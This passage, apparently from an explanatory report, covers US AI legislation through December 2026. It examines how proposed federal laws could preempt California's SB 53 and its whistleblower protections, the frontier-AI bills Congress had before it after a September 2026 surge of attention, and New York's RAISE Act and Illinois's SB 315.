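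On December 8, a new text of the defence bill appeared, titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was still a draft awaiting introduction in the House, and there is no confirmation that it includes the AI whistleblower amendment. The amendment could have fit, since the bill has whole divisions on water projects and forests. But bipartisan support does not guarantee a place in the final bill. A year earlier, negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan amendment about semiconductors, MeriTalk reported.

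### How a federal law could undo SB 53

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal law can instead set a minimum standard and let states go further. Grassley's bill has no clause that overrides state law, so SB 53 could remain in force alongside it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Both had already worked on the problems raised by the 2024 reporting. Trahan had written to Altman with Senator Warren in August 2024, and Obernolte had agreed to introduce the House version of Grassley's whistleblower bill.

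Their draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it.

The draft federal law would repeat much of SB 53. It has the same revenue threshold for large developers and similar thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its fines would be higher, at up to $1 million a day, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

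If Congress displaced a California safety tester's right to warn the state of a catastrophic danger, she would need an equivalent federal right to keep that protection. The federal draft contains whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive because it does not specifically regulate AI development, but it protects only reports of violations.

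An override would also stop California from fixing its law. The rules on training and evaluation that OpenAI requested in August 2026 would regulate development, so California probably could not enforce them while the override lasted. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling".

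There is a reasonable case for a single, strong federal law. Companies could follow one set of rules, and staff outside California, New York and Illinois would gain protections that their states have not passed. But a weak federal law that overrides state laws could leave California's workers worse off.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. The Senate blocked one attempt in July 2025, and negotiators left another out of that December's defence bill, according to MeriTalk.

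### What Congress did after September 2026

September 2026 is a rough test of whether public attention is enough to make Congress act. Attention to AI risk rose sharply that month as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier.

Senate majority leader John Thune, a Republican, was already negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which retells a Reuters report. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

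Cruz had scheduled a committee session to work on legislation before the August recess but then cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The Senate was therefore interested in AI legislation before the September surge, although the surge may have made the negotiators more ambitious. They were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

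*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 the window for Congress to pass anything before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that the companies would control. He wanted to use unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He chose a narrow bill because he thought a broader one could not pass before the elections, and probably not in the weeks after.

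Members of Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI in front of them by December 4, Transformer reported, but had passed none of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
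- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Trahan had faced heavy criticism in June for the three-year override in her draft with Obernolte, so opposition to preemption may have influenced her proposals more than the September news did.

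The surge may have helped produce stronger proposals, but it did not produce a law within three months. That is a short time for Congress, so the result is little evidence of what might pass in 2027. The effect of press coverage is also hard to separate from the effects of the attack itself and the companies' own requests for regulation. Meanwhile, federal reviews of new frontier models remained voluntary under an executive order President Trump signed in June, just as the companies' 2023 commitments to the White House had been.

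### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 does, and the state has opened a register for them. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that companies will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost a company up to $1 million.

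New York had less need than California for a new whistleblower rule. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect whistleblowers only when they report legal violations, and New York is the exception.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

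California's legislature had already approved the 72-hour deadline and annual audits in SB 1047, and SB 53 also included audits until Senator Wiener removed them. This suggests that legislators borrowed these provisions from earlier bills, though New York's legislators were working on their own bill at the same time as California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework.

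The Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted the Illinois law either, because Trahan's office had listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws by June 4, more than six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Advocacy groups may have carried ideas between states, as Encode did when it sponsored SB 53 and endorsed Grassley's bill. Neither state's main additions match a particular news story, and crediting one would require a committee analysis or a sponsor's statement like those linking the 2024 reporting to SB 1047.
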